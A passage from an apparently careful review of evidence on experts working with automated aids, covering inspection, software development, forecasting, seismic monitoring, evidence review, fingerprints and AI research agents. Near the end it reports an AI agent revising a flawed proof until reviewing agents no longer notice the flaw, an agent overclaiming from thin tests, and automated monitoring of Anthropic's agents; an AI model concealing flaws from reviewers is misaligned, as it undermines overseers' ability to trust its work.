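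Vaccaro and colleagues' first review of pooled results found no significant effect of explanations, but their second found a positive association. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of the problem is the question researchers usually test, which is whether explaining a recommendation helps people accept it at the right times. Experts may want something other than a recommendation. Aids tend to be most accurate on straightforward cases, where experts need them least, and experts often complain that aids alert them to things they already know.

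The team tested eight kinds of information on 25 physicians, who thought aloud while deciding how to treat complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. These included what was unusual about the patient, what other physicians had done, and a recommended plan. Each kind tended to influence a different part of the physicians' reasoning, such as helping them resolve a contradiction or consider an alternative. Physicians valued information that added to what they knew and fitted the decision they were making.

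This evidence about how physicians reason and what they find helpful is useful to designers, but it doesn't show that the physicians chose better treatments. That would be hard to measure because sepsis guidelines leave much about fluids and drugs unsettled.

### Showing what the automation is doing

Transparency is broader than explanation. It covers how far an aid shows what it is doing, why, and with what level of confidence, whether or not it has given advice. The word can also mean the opposite, as in remote control, where engineers call a system transparent when the operator hardly notices it. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, suggest the word "apparency" for automation whose workings people can see.

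*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on this kind of transparency. The results were most promising when people had to accept or reject an aid's proposals, or supervise automation and step in when needed. In several of the experiments with proposals, people who saw more of the aid's reasoning accepted more good plans and rejected more bad ones. People who only watched the automation benefited less consistently. The extra information raised workload in only two experiments, so concern about overloading people seems exaggerated.

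Most participants were students or other lay people. Van de Merwe and colleagues count four experiments with experts, but in two of them the experts were car drivers, which leaves one with airline pilots and one with nuclear operators. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people.

The experiments also disagree about what a transparent display should contain. Nearly half followed a model with three levels of information: what the automation is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Skraaning and colleagues found that designers had put different content at the same level, even in the laboratory that developed the model, and that there was weak support for the model's predictions about workload and situation awareness. When an experiment finds no effect of transparency, the reason might therefore be a poor display just as easily as a problem with transparency itself.

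The strongest evidence about experts comes from nuclear work. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator. The first two concerned automation of single components, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. Transparent displays showed this automatic activity next to the component itself, and the second experiment added spoken messages about it. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators with these displays responded faster to disturbances, noticed more deviations and found the work less demanding. Their situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, where the spoken messages gave the cause of equipment failures as well as what had failed.

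In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures and ran the plant through a cold start, while the crew monitored it and stepped in when it was interrupted. New displays showed the automation's current step, what it had done and what came next. The earlier benefit did not recur, and operators did no better at reaching their goals. Their workload and situation awareness were unchanged, but they noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked its state less often.

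Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in applying the principle to automation that acts as an agent. The cause could be the kind of automation, since following a long chain of actions is harder than seeing that a valve has closed. It could equally be the layout, since the first two experiments put information where operators were already looking, while the third put it on separate screens that may have drawn their attention away from the plant. An experiment that showed a procedure's progress on the ordinary plant displays could distinguish between these explanations.

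If the layout explanation is right, the side view of the wing cover should have shading over the stretches of data that the software has removed, because the inspector is searching that view for flaws near the back wall. A separate log of the software's processing steps would contain the same facts, but she would have to leave the scan to read it.

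## What has been measured in engineering work?

Checking seems to be the weak point in the engineering work that researchers have measured. Trainee inspectors accepted about half of an aid's mistakes and introduced errors into some of its correct measurements. At a software company where AI helped developers roughly double their output, each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review, and a larger share of human reviews were approvals without comment. Few of the inspection studies tested experienced inspectors, and none compared people with an aid to people without one.

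### Flaws that were already in the data

In non-destructive testing, the central judgement is whether a signal indicates a flaw. Nuclear power plants, like aircraft makers, have automated collecting signals more than interpreting them. In an *encoded* ultrasonic examination, a motorised mechanism moves the probe, an encoder records its position, and analysts read the stored data. If a flaw is found later, investigators can check whether it was visible in the stored data.

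Sanquist and Harrison (2021), in *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describe cases at two plants. At one of them, Shearon Harris, a 2013 review found a 0.26-inch (6.6 mm) signal that analysts had missed the year before. According to an analysis of the causes, the signal was hard to detect. The commission's inspectors added that cramped quarters, noise, distraction and long hours may have contributed to the miss.

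The crack at Palisades went unrecognised for much longer. In 2018, a visual inspection found a leak in the lid of the reactor vessel, and the old data showed that a crack in one of the lid's tubes had been growing for 12 years. Analysts had attributed the signal to the shape of the tube. Their training had concentrated on cracks in the outer surface, and they didn't think the inner surface could crack. They also compared each scan only with the one before it, so they never saw how much the signal had grown overall.

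Sanquist and Harrison think *satisfaction of report*, or relying too much on what an earlier examiner wrote, played a part at Palisades. This resembles automation bias, with a colleague's report in place of the aid's output. No aid misled the analysts at either plant, so these cases are not evidence against decision support. An aid that lined up all 12 years of scans might even have revealed the crack. But the two cases drew attention because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often analysts miss flaws. A signal is also easier to see once somebody knows where to look.

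### An aid that measured flaws

Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, published three experiments on reading the data from mechanised inspections. One tested an aid that finds and measures flaws, a subject she chose after a risk analysis in which experts seemed to worry less about a method because it had such software. Sanquist and Harrison later wrote, mistakenly, that there were no reports on how people analyse encoded data, and drew mainly on radiology and on interviews with seven specialists.

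Her participants were 70 trainees in non-destructive testing, and she analysed data from 68 of them. They knew the basic methods but had never evaluated this kind of data, so they first had half an hour of training. Each trainee then received seven eddy-current scans of welds from spent nuclear fuel canisters. Eddy-current testing uses electromagnetism to find flaws at or near a surface. The scans contained 36 signals from real, deliberately produced defects. The trainees also received a report, supposedly from an automated aid, that listed each defect and its size, and they had to check and correct it.

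Bertović had written the report herself and planted seven mistakes in it. All the trainees got the same report, but she told half of them that the aid was "almost always" correct and the other half that it was "not always" correct.

| Planted mistake | Number | Accepted by the average trainee |
|---|---|---|
| Defect missing from the report | 3 | 1.75 (58%) |
| Wrong size | 2 | 0.97 (49%) |
| False alarm | 2 | 1.07 (54%) |
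| Total | 7 | 3.79 (54%) |

Every trainee accepted at least one of the mistakes. No group worked without an aid, so we don't know how many of the three unreported defects the trainees would have missed anyway. The false alarms and wrong sizes are better evidence of misuse, because the trainees only had to check items listed in the report.

Bertović recorded the trainees' screens and had usable recordings for 44 people. Only 57 per cent of them zoomed in on all 36 defects, and 39 per cent measured them all, although the instructions required both. Trainees who overlooked two or three of the unreported defects had zoomed in much less often than the rest (*d* = 1.56). Zooming was less strongly linked to false alarms and wrong sizes (*d* = 0.63), and how often trainees measured was not significantly linked to those errors. Some trainees may have measured a defect, got a result that differed from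 the aid's and still accepted the aid's.

The two descriptions of the aid made no difference to how the trainees rated its performance afterwards. Bertović concluded that the descriptions hadn't worked and did not pursue their effect on errors. The trainees' own experience with the aid probably mattered more. The first mistake always came within the first two scans, and people who spotted a mistake among the first seven defects accepted an average of 2.9 of the aid's seven mistakes, compared with 4.1 for those who caught their first one later. The people who spotted one early may just have been more careful. The aid was wrong on 18 per cent of its items, starting almost at once, so the trainees had little chance to develop the complacency that builds up over months of correct output.

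### How checking made the sizes worse

By checking the aid's report, the trainees raised the share of defects found from 91 to 94 per cent, but lowered the share of those defects with the correct size from 94 to 86 per cent.

The damage came from trainees changing sizes that were already right. The aid found and correctly measured 31 defects, but the average trainee changed about three of those sizes to wrong ones and rejected only about one of the aid's two wrong sizes. Seventy-one per cent of the trainees changed at least one correct size to a wrong one.

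The sizing rule was easy to get wrong. A defect appears on the scan as a patch of pixels that differ from the background. The trainee had to find the highest pixel value in the patch, which determined the cut-off for that defect. In one example from the thesis, the highest value was 159 and the cut-off was 106. Pixels at or above the cut-off counted as part of the defect if they were connected to the highest one through shared sides, not just corners. A spreadsheet calculated the cut-off once the trainee typed the highest value into the right cell. A trainee who forgot to enter the value, used another defect's cut-off or included pixels that touched only at a corner would get the wrong size.

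Bertović calls these changes disuse because people rejected correct output, but she suspects the cause was slips with the spreadsheet or a misunderstanding of the rule. The data give some support to this. Trainees who thought they had done better than the aid did not change more of its correct answers to wrong ones than other trainees did, and neither did those who had caught it making a mistake early on. The trainees who changed correct answers may have been checking the aid as she had asked, but with measurements less accurate than the aid's.

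If so, telling inspectors to check more would help with detection but could make sizing worse. Suppose the aid correctly measures a delamination on the wing cover at 55 square millimetres in a place where the limit is 60. An inspector who remeasures it carelessly and gets 65 would reject a good part. She needs a measuring method at least as accurate as the aid's, or a rule for what to do when the two measurements disagree.

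About 60 per cent of the trainees in this experiment both misused and disused the aid, accepting more than one of its mistakes and also spoiling something it had got right. The counts of misuse and disuse were almost unrelated (*r* = −.09), so we can't sort the trainees into those who trusted the aid too much and those who trusted it too little.

### Does a second inspector help?

Neither American plant had an independent second review of the data. Sanquist and Harrison recommend that two analysts read the data without seeing each other's results. One company they spoke to already does this routinely. Adding a second person might cause *social loafing*, where people make less effort because someone else shares the work. Bertović found no sign of this in two experiments with ultrasonic scans.

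In the first, she analysed results from 29 people, 23 trainees and 6 researchers. Each read the same 20 scans twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing a partner would do the task after them. They missed about one of the 37 defects either way. They got five sizes wrong when they thought they were alone and six when they expected a partner, but the difference was not significant.

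In the second experiment, 55 trainees, trainers and researchers checked another inspector's report on the same 37 defects. The report left out three defects, gave eight wrong sizes and included two false alarms. Half of the participants read that the inspector had years of experience, which Bertović expected to make them less careful. It made no measurable difference, probably because the report was so poor. Participants in both groups rated their own performance above the inspector's.

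Participants removed most of the false alarms from the earlier report and found some of the defects missing from it, but on average they returned as many wrong sizes as they had received. The sizing aid similarly improved detection but not sizing. Distrust of machines is less likely to explain the trouble with sizes, since it also occurred in this experiment, where the earlier report supposedly came from a person.

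These results are only mildly reassuring about second inspectors. The first experiment was small, and people who do the same short task twice may well do it the same way both times. The second tested a colleague who was clearly unreliable, whereas the analysts at Palisades relied on earlier reports that nobody had reason to doubt. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues (2013) did find that people monitored an automated system less when they believed a partner was monitoring it too, though the effect shrank when they expected feedback on their own performance.

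Bertović's participants were also anonymous, while working inspectors sign their reports. She kept them anonymous because of an earlier study by Gaal and colleagues, in which experienced inspectors who feared that their superiors would judge them spent hours on an area they would normally have finished far sooner. They returned to their usual way of working once the researchers promised anonymity. An experiment with professionals can therefore measure unusually careful work if the participants think their jobs depend on it.

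### Three models and two panels

The trial by Tunukovic and colleagues is closest to the wing cover, and its headline result is that combining models raised the F1 score by up to 17.2 per cent over a single model. The F1 score combines two figures. *Precision* is the share of marks that are real defects, which physicians call positive predictive value. *Recall* is the hit rate. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

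F1 equals 2*H* / (2*H* + *M* + *A*), where *H* is the number of hits, *M* the number of misses and *A* the number of false alarms. A perfect score is 1. On the panel with 24 defects, the autoencoder had 22 hits, 2 misses and 5 false alarms, so its F1 was 44/51, or 0.863.

The other two models were an object detector, which searches the C-scan, and a slower model that works through the full three-dimensional data.

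| System | Panel with 24 defects: misses, false alarms, F1 | Panel with 12 defects: misses, false alarms, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 2, 5, 0.863 | 1, 2, 0.880 |
| Object detector | 0, 2, 0.960 | 0, 2, 0.923 |
| Three-dimensional model | 0, 4, 0.923 | 0, 5, 0.828 |
| All three combined | 0, 0, 1.000 | 0, 0, 1.000 |

The 17.2 figure appears to be the difference between the combination's score, 1.000, and the weakest single result, 0.828. The object detector alone found all 36 defects. The combination improved on the detector's score by 4 points on one panel and about 8 on the other, by removing two false alarms from each.

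F1 also weights misses and false alarms equally. A model that found all 24 defects but raised two false alarms would score 0.960, while one that missed two defects and raised no false alarms would score 0.957, almost the same, despite letting two defects through. For inspection, separate counts of misses and false alarms are more useful than F1.

The combined system ran the slow model only on the areas where the two fast models gave different results. It took 94 seconds for the first panel and 57 for the second, whereas running the slow model on everything would have taken 221 and 380 seconds. These are computing times on a laptop and exclude the scan itself and any human work.

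No inspector took part in the trial, although both the marks-only version and review by exception depend on one. Tunukovic and colleagues mention Bertović's finding that people misuse and disuse such aids, but they assume an inspector who does neither. The trial tested only the models, on artificial defects in two panels, so it can't show whether inspectors find more defects with the marks than without them, how long they take to review nine disputed areas, or which degree of automation works best. The team also had no human times for these panels, so they compare their own times, which are in seconds, with the 40 minutes or more that an inspector reportedly needs for a part about twice the size.

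### Developers who felt faster

Software engineers use a different kind of aid, which writes code that a developer then has to judge. The best-known trial is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one.

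The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut this time by 20 per cent, but they had taken 19 per cent longer on the tasks where they could use AI.

People's impressions of whether an aid saves them time are therefore poor evidence, even when those people are experts who have just done the work. METR didn't establish why the developers misjudged the time. Waiting for the AI, reading its suggestions and correcting them all took time, and developers may notice that time less than the effort of writing code themselves. The slowdown is a narrower result, because it came from a few people who knew their projects extremely well, and more than half of them had not used that AI code editor before.

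METR started a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). The estimates had moved towards a speed-up. With AI, developers from the first trial took about 18 per cent less time and new recruits 4 per cent less, though neither estimate differed clearly from zero. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. If AI helps most on those tasks, the trial would understate its benefit. Mainly for this reason, METR considered the new figures unreliable and set about changing the design.

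### One company's attempt to double its output

A study of a whole company avoids this difficulty because nobody has to give up the AI, but it lacks random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it.

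The company came close to the target in April 2026, ten months later. To estimate how much of the rise was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer first used it, and adjusted for changes in output among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. If a developer goes from 10 pull requests a month to 13 after adopting AI, while the comparison group goes from 10 to 11, the rise attributed to AI is about 18 per cent (1.3/1.1 ≈ 1.18), instead of the full 30.

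On this measure, a developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when she started using AI and kept rising as she used it more. It doubled only after roughly nine months. Working longer explains at most a fifth of the gain. The added pull requests were larger, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The evidence that AI raised output is fairly strong, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and someone might start as a busy project begins. The company also paid for unlimited use of the tools, so He and colleagues regard the company's results as an upper bound rather than typical. Pull requests are also an imperfect measure of work, particularly after management has made them the target.

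Three differences help reconcile these findings with METR's. The company's gains were concentrated in newer codebases and barely present in old ones, while METR's developers worked on mature projects. The gains also grew with months of practice, which many of METR's developers hadn't had with their editor. Most of the company's use came after METR's study, with better models.

Human review didn't keep up as AI came to write more of the pull requests, reaching about 90 per cent by the end, according to the company's own labels. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. When people did review, they increasingly approved without comment.

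The number of changes that developers later undid or repaired did not rise relative to output. Perhaps the code was as good as before and needed less human attention. But developers only undo or repair a change after somebody notices a fault, so the count leaves out faults that nobody has found yet, just as the crack at Palisades wasn't counted as a miss for 12 years.

### Can the studies be compared?

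They measured different things in different people, as the table shows.

| Study | Who did the work | Errors or defects | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanquist and Harrison | Professional analysts | Natural | Flaws found later in stored data |
| Bertović, sizing aid | Trainees | Real defects, with mistakes planted in the aid's report | Correctness and checking |
| Bertović, second inspector | Mostly trainees | Real defects, with mistakes planted in a colleague's report | Correctness |
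| Tunukovic and colleagues | Nobody; models only | Artificial defects | Correctness and computing time |
| METR | Experienced developers | None planted | Time per task |
| He and colleagues | One company's developers | Natural | Output, review and later repairs |

Planting errors lets researchers count the ones people miss, but it makes errors far more common than they are in most real work. It also doesn't guarantee that the researchers know the right answers. Bertović meant to plant nine mistakes in the colleague's report but later found there were 13, because some of the original inspector's reference sizes disagreed with a computer's. She points out that researchers can only be certain of a real defect's size if they cut the part open.

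The inspection experiments measured correctness but didn't test whether an aid saves inspectors time. The developer studies measured speed or output, with professionals doing their own work, but had no independent list of the faults in the code. Neither field has yet shown that an aid makes experienced engineers both faster and at least as accurate.

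## What has been measured in scientific work?

Scientists often improve on software's output, but they add less as the software gets better, and in some fields nobody can tell whether they add anything. Weather forecasters have beaten single computer models but not the best combination of models. Analysts who watch for nuclear tests have had to delete about half the events on an automatically generated list and add many that were missing. When AI agents attempted two whole research projects, they managed the engineering but produced papers that experts rejected.

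Measuring what a scientist adds requires a right answer that doesn't come from her or the software. Of four long-established kinds of semi-automatic work, only weather forecasting routinely provides such an answer.

| Work | What the software does | What the scientist does | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | Calculates temperature, rain and wind | Edits the forecast | Thermometers and rain gauges |
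| Seismic monitoring | Finds signals and groups them into events | Corrects, deletes and adds events | Mostly the analysts' own bulletin |
| Evidence review | Rates a clinical trial's risk of bias | Accepts or changes the rating | Other reviewers' ratings |
| Fingerprint comparison | Lists the most similar prints in a database | Compares each print with the mark | Experimenters who know whose print it is |

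### What weather forecasters add

A forecaster starts from *guidance*, the output of a model that calculates how the atmosphere will change. Weather services usually correct this output statistically before she sees it. They compare past forecasts for a place with the weather that followed and remove recurring errors, such as forecasts of night temperatures that are always too high in one valley. The forecaster then changes whatever she thinks is still wrong.

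Jeffrey Baars and Clifford Mass (2005) compared corrected model forecasts with the forecasts of the US National Weather Service at 29 places over a year. A plain average of three corrected models did at least as well as the forecasters at nearly all of these places. The forecasters did best relative to the models for the first day ahead and when temperatures were far from normal.

*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (David Novak and colleagues, 2014) covers a longer period at a national centre. For an inch or more of rain in the first 24 hours, the centre's forecasters scored 20 to 40 per cent better than the two main American models and 5 to 15 per cent better than the leading European one. They also improved on corrected guidance for maximum temperatures several days ahead, and the improvement was usually large when they changed the guidance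 by 8 °F (4.4 °C) or more. For extreme rain, they helped most at short range. But they did not beat the best guidance available at about the same time, which combined many model runs and corrected them for local conditions.

The same forecasters therefore added a great deal, a little or nothing, depending on which software they were compared with. A trial of the ultrasonic aid could mislead in the same way, because inspectors who did better than one model might not do better than three combined, which a factory could use instead. The success of large changes to the guidance also fits Meehl's argument about the broken leg, since forecasters probably made such changes only when they had a definite reason.

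Since 2025, weather services have also run AI models, which learn from decades of past weather instead of solving physical equations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put one into regular service in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20 per cent over physics-based models on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration followed in December with a model that needs 0.3 per cent of the computing power of its physics-based counterpart. It predicts cyclone tracks better at long lead times but predicts cyclone strength worse.

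Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center could consult an AI model from Google DeepMind during the 2025 Atlantic season. In a preliminary analysis by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, the model's five-day forecasts misplaced storms by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main American physics-based model. It also predicted tracks more accurately than the centre's official forecasts. Experts with an aid therefore did worse than the aid alone, as in the pooled experiments of Vaccaro and colleagues. But this was only one season, and the forecasters had no long record from which to judge in advance which of their many models to follow.

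AI models are less accurate for weather unlike their training data. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a physics-based model was still more accurate for record heat, cold and wind, which the AI models tended to underestimate. Baars and Mass found that forecasters were most useful in unusual weather. On such days, a forecaster could still improve the forecast by noticing when the two kinds of model give different forecasts and knowing which to doubt. The 2025 study tested only models, so it doesn't show whether forecasters do this successfully.

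### Looking for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions. An underground test shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so the organisation has to keep track of earthquakes too. Software and analysts divide the work like this:

1. Software picks out signals at each station and estimates when they arrived and from which direction.
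2. It searches for sets of signals that a single event could have caused, and calculates where and when that event took place.
3. It produces three automatic lists within hours, each based on more data than the one before.
4. Analysts go through the last list. They correct arrival times, move signals from one event to another, recalculate locations, delete false events and search for missing ones.
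5. The organisation issues the result as the Reviewed Event Bulletin, usually some days later.

In *Global Seismic Monitoring as Probabilistic Inference* (2010), Nimar Arora and colleagues compared the final automatic list of events with the events that analysts accepted. The list contained roughly 70 per cent of the accepted events, and slightly more than half of its entries were false. For every 100 accepted events, the list would therefore have had about 150 entries, of which the analysts would have kept about 70 and deleted about 80. They would have added the other 30 or so events themselves.

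The comparison doesn't show how many of the 70 needed correction. It counted an event as found if the automatic location was within 5 degrees (about 550 kilometres) and the time within 50 seconds, so an entry could count as found and still put an explosion in the wrong country.

Analysts clearly do a lot here, and deleting 80 false events must make the list more useful. Their accuracy is harder to judge because the comparison treats their list as the truth, so they score 100 per cent by definition. If better software found a real event they had missed, it would count as a false alarm.

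Better software does seem to leave analysts less to contribute, as in weather forecasting. Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth (2013) built a replacement program, NET-VISA, which missed about 60 per cent fewer events than the software then in use and found some that the analysts had missed. With NET-VISA, analysts would still have to add about 12 events per 100, down from 30.

### Rating clinical trials

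A *systematic review* gathers all the trials of a treatment and weighs their results. Reviewers must judge each trial's *risk of bias*, the chance that the way researchers ran it distorted the result. For example, patients may have known which treatment they were getting. Jardim, Rose and colleagues (2022) note in *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* that this task normally needs two trained reviewers.

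RobotReviewer, a program trained on earlier reviews, proposes ratings for several kinds of bias and highlights the sentences that support each rating. In *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*, Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues (2019) tested it with 41 volunteers who had experience of such reviews. Each volunteer assessed four randomly chosen articles. For two of them, the program supplied ratings and highlighted text that the volunteer could change.

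The average time per article was 755 seconds with the program and 824 without it, a saving of 8 per cent, or about 25 per cent after adjustment. The volunteers accepted 301 of the program's 328 ratings but left only 62 per cent of the highlighted text unchanged.

*Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature*, a survey of the field, reports a much larger saving. In one review, people took 23 hours and 40 minutes to rate 16 studies for bias, while the program RobotReviewer took 2 hours and 12 minutes. But the people rated seven kinds of bias and the program only four, and the program's time did not include anyone checking its ratings. A reviewer who has to read the article before approving the program's rating will save much less.

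The volunteers may have accepted 92 per cent of ratings because the ratings were good or because they deferred to the program. In studies where people and the program rated trials separately, they agreed on 65 per cent of ratings on average, compared with 79 per cent for two people, according to *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials*. People thus seem to agree with the program much more often when they see its rating first. The gap is large, but it only hints at automation bias because the articles and raters differed between these studies.

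Trained people agreed with each other on 79 per cent of ratings, so a program's disagreement with one of them doesn't necessarily mean the program is wrong. The program's agreement with people ranged from 39 to 91 per cent, depending on the type of bias.

Language models' ratings match those of reviewers more often. Honghao Lai and colleagues (2024) had two models rate the risk of bias in 30 trials, and 84.5 and 89.5 per cent of the ratings matched those of experienced reviewers. A 2025 study by Lai's group tested both bias rating and data extraction on 107 trials of complementary medicine. The models alone were at least 95 per cent accurate, and people working with them were at least 97 per cent accurate. Rating a trial's risk of bias took 5.9 minutes with a model's help and 10.4 minutes by the usual method.

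In that study, the person added a little accuracy and still saved time. The gain was about two percentage points, which could remove nearly half of the remaining errors. It was measured against a reference answer that people produced, so some of it may reflect a shared way of applying the rules.

### Fingerprint examiners and the top of the list

When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, a computer can search millions of stored prints for similar ones. It returns a ranked list of candidates, each with a similarity score. An examiner compares the crime-scene print with each candidate and concludes that they came from the same finger, that they came from different fingers, or that the comparison is inconclusive.

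Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether the order of the list affects that decision. Their main experiment, also published as a journal article in 2012, involved 23 qualified examiners who believed they were doing ordinary casework. Each received 160 marks of medium or low quality, half with 10 candidates and half with 20, for a total of 2,400 comparisons per examiner and 55,200 in all. The researchers had inserted the true match into about half of the lists, at or near the top or bottom.

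The examiners failed to identify 27.4 per cent of the true matches. The position of the match did not significantly affect this rate, which ranged from 26 per cent at the top of the list to 31 per cent low on it. But they spent longer on a true match when it came first, and when they compared prints quickly, they were more likely to miss a match further down than one at the top.

Position seemed to matter more for the opposite mistake, false identification. Examiners made 49 false identifications, mostly of the first or second candidate, and in some cases they overlooked the true match further down. In 37 of the 49 cases, the examiner had named more than one match on the same list, which cannot be correct, so these may have been mouse slips. Most of the other 12 were also near the top, but there were too few to establish much about lists that contained the true match.

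The computer lists the most similar prints first, so either similarity or position could explain the errors. Dror and Wertheim reply that an examiner guided by similarity would have picked the true match when it was on the list. This doesn't fully rule out similarity, because an examiner who fails to recognise the true match may choose the closest of the other prints, which is probably near the top.

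A second experiment, with new prints, is more informative because the researchers shuffled some lists so that a candidate's place no longer reflected its similarity. The 31 false identifications again clustered near the top, but the analysis combined shuffled and ordinary lists. Examiners also missed more true matches in the shuffled lists. Shuffling had given those matches lower scores on average, so the scores as well as the order may have caused the extra misses.

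Shuffling every list might prevent some false identifications but also lead examiners to miss more true matches, so it is not an obvious remedy. The same trade-off would arise if the ultrasonic aid sorted its marks by confidence. The inspector would give the top marks more attention, which is sensible if they are more likely to be flaws, but she might also accept them too readily.

The examiners made errors, but they were essential because the computer always returns a first candidate, even when the right person isn't in the database. In the main experiment, 1,848 lists contained no match, and a system that accepted the first candidate would have named the wrong person for all of them. A system that rejected candidates below some score would do better, but the experiment didn't test one.

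### Can AI agents do the whole project?

The programs above take over particular steps, whereas AI agents can attempt an entire project, from reading the literature to writing the paper. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents got each paper's research question but not its findings. They had six days, $3,000 of access to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and time on powerful computers. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

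The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticized badly chosen data, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence and writing that obscured what the agents had done.

The agents' initial ideas resembled those of the original authors, but the agents abandoned them too soon, often after one small test. One agent, studying the personas that language models adopt, planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other, studying how to detect when new data differ from the data a model learned from, tried a few signals, found that none worked and claimed that no such signal existed. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for the model unspent.

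The agents could also ask other AI programs to review their drafts. One reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than changing their approach. This suggests that the models were better at finding faults than at deciding what to do about them. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

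Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. Bias can't explain every fault, though, since both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. The study didn't test whether a scientist could have rescued the projects by stepping in after five hours, because the original authors judged the work only at the end.

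### Mathematicians who step in

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system designed for such intervention. The mathematician and a coordinating agent agree on a question and goals. Other agents then search the literature, write code and attempt proofs in parallel, while reviewing agents look for mistakes. The mathematician can redirect them at any time.

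The topologist Marc Lackenby used the system on an open problem in group theory. One agent produced a proof, and a reviewing agent found a gap in it. Lackenby read the rejected proof, thought its strategy was clever and saw how to fill the gap. The system wrote up the corrected proof, which he then generalised. He found that the system worked best when the user knew the area.

Neither Lackenby nor the system had solved the problem alone, so the case looks like complementarity. But it is one success that the system's developers chose to report, and nobody knows how long Lackenby would have needed without the system. Another mathematician valued the system for quickly showing him that an approach would not work. He said he could have spent a week on it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that other users found the system less helpful.

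The system also solved 23 of 48 problems (48 per cent) on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level questions, compared with 19 per cent for the underlying model alone. This was a record in May 2026, but newer models have since far exceeded it. No mathematician took part, so the test does not measure how much an expert adds to the agents' performance.

Zheng and colleagues also describe how an agent that can't repair a flawed proof may keep revising it until the reviewing agents no longer notice the flaw. The flaw can then be hard for people to spot too, especially since mathematicians tend to associate neat typesetting with careful reasoning. A system can write a 20-page proof in minutes, but an expert needs days to check it, so mathematics may run short of reviewing time, like the software company where AI doubled developers' output.

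Evidence about how AI affects ordinary research teams is scarce. A much-cited 2024 preprint on AI and materials scientists should not count towards it, because MIT disavowed the paper in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), saying it has "no confidence" in the data.

### How much research does Claude lead?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development its model Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale used in the index, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. At AL0 no AI is involved, and at AL5 the AI works without any person. At AL3 it collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

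Anthropic classified 26 per cent of the work it measured in August as AL4, up from less than 1 per cent in February. About two thirds was still close collaboration (AL3), and the two levels together made up more than 90 per cent. None of the work had reached AL5.

These figures are uncertain because Anthropic drew them from internal records, such as Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The rise since February is probably too large to be an artefact of the ratings, but the exact level could easily be wrong.

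The index also measures the level of automation, not the quality of the results, which helps to reconcile it with the rejected papers. An agent that builds and runs an experiment from a short instruction could count as leading that task, even if a researcher chose the question and later threw the result away. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving a known score, which agents are better at. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of a test in which AI systems rerun published studies from their code and data. Their success rate rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later.

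According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Supervision at this scale is mostly automatic. One program checks every action before it is carried out and blocks about one in 47,000. Another flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

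## Do experts lose skill when they rely on an aid?

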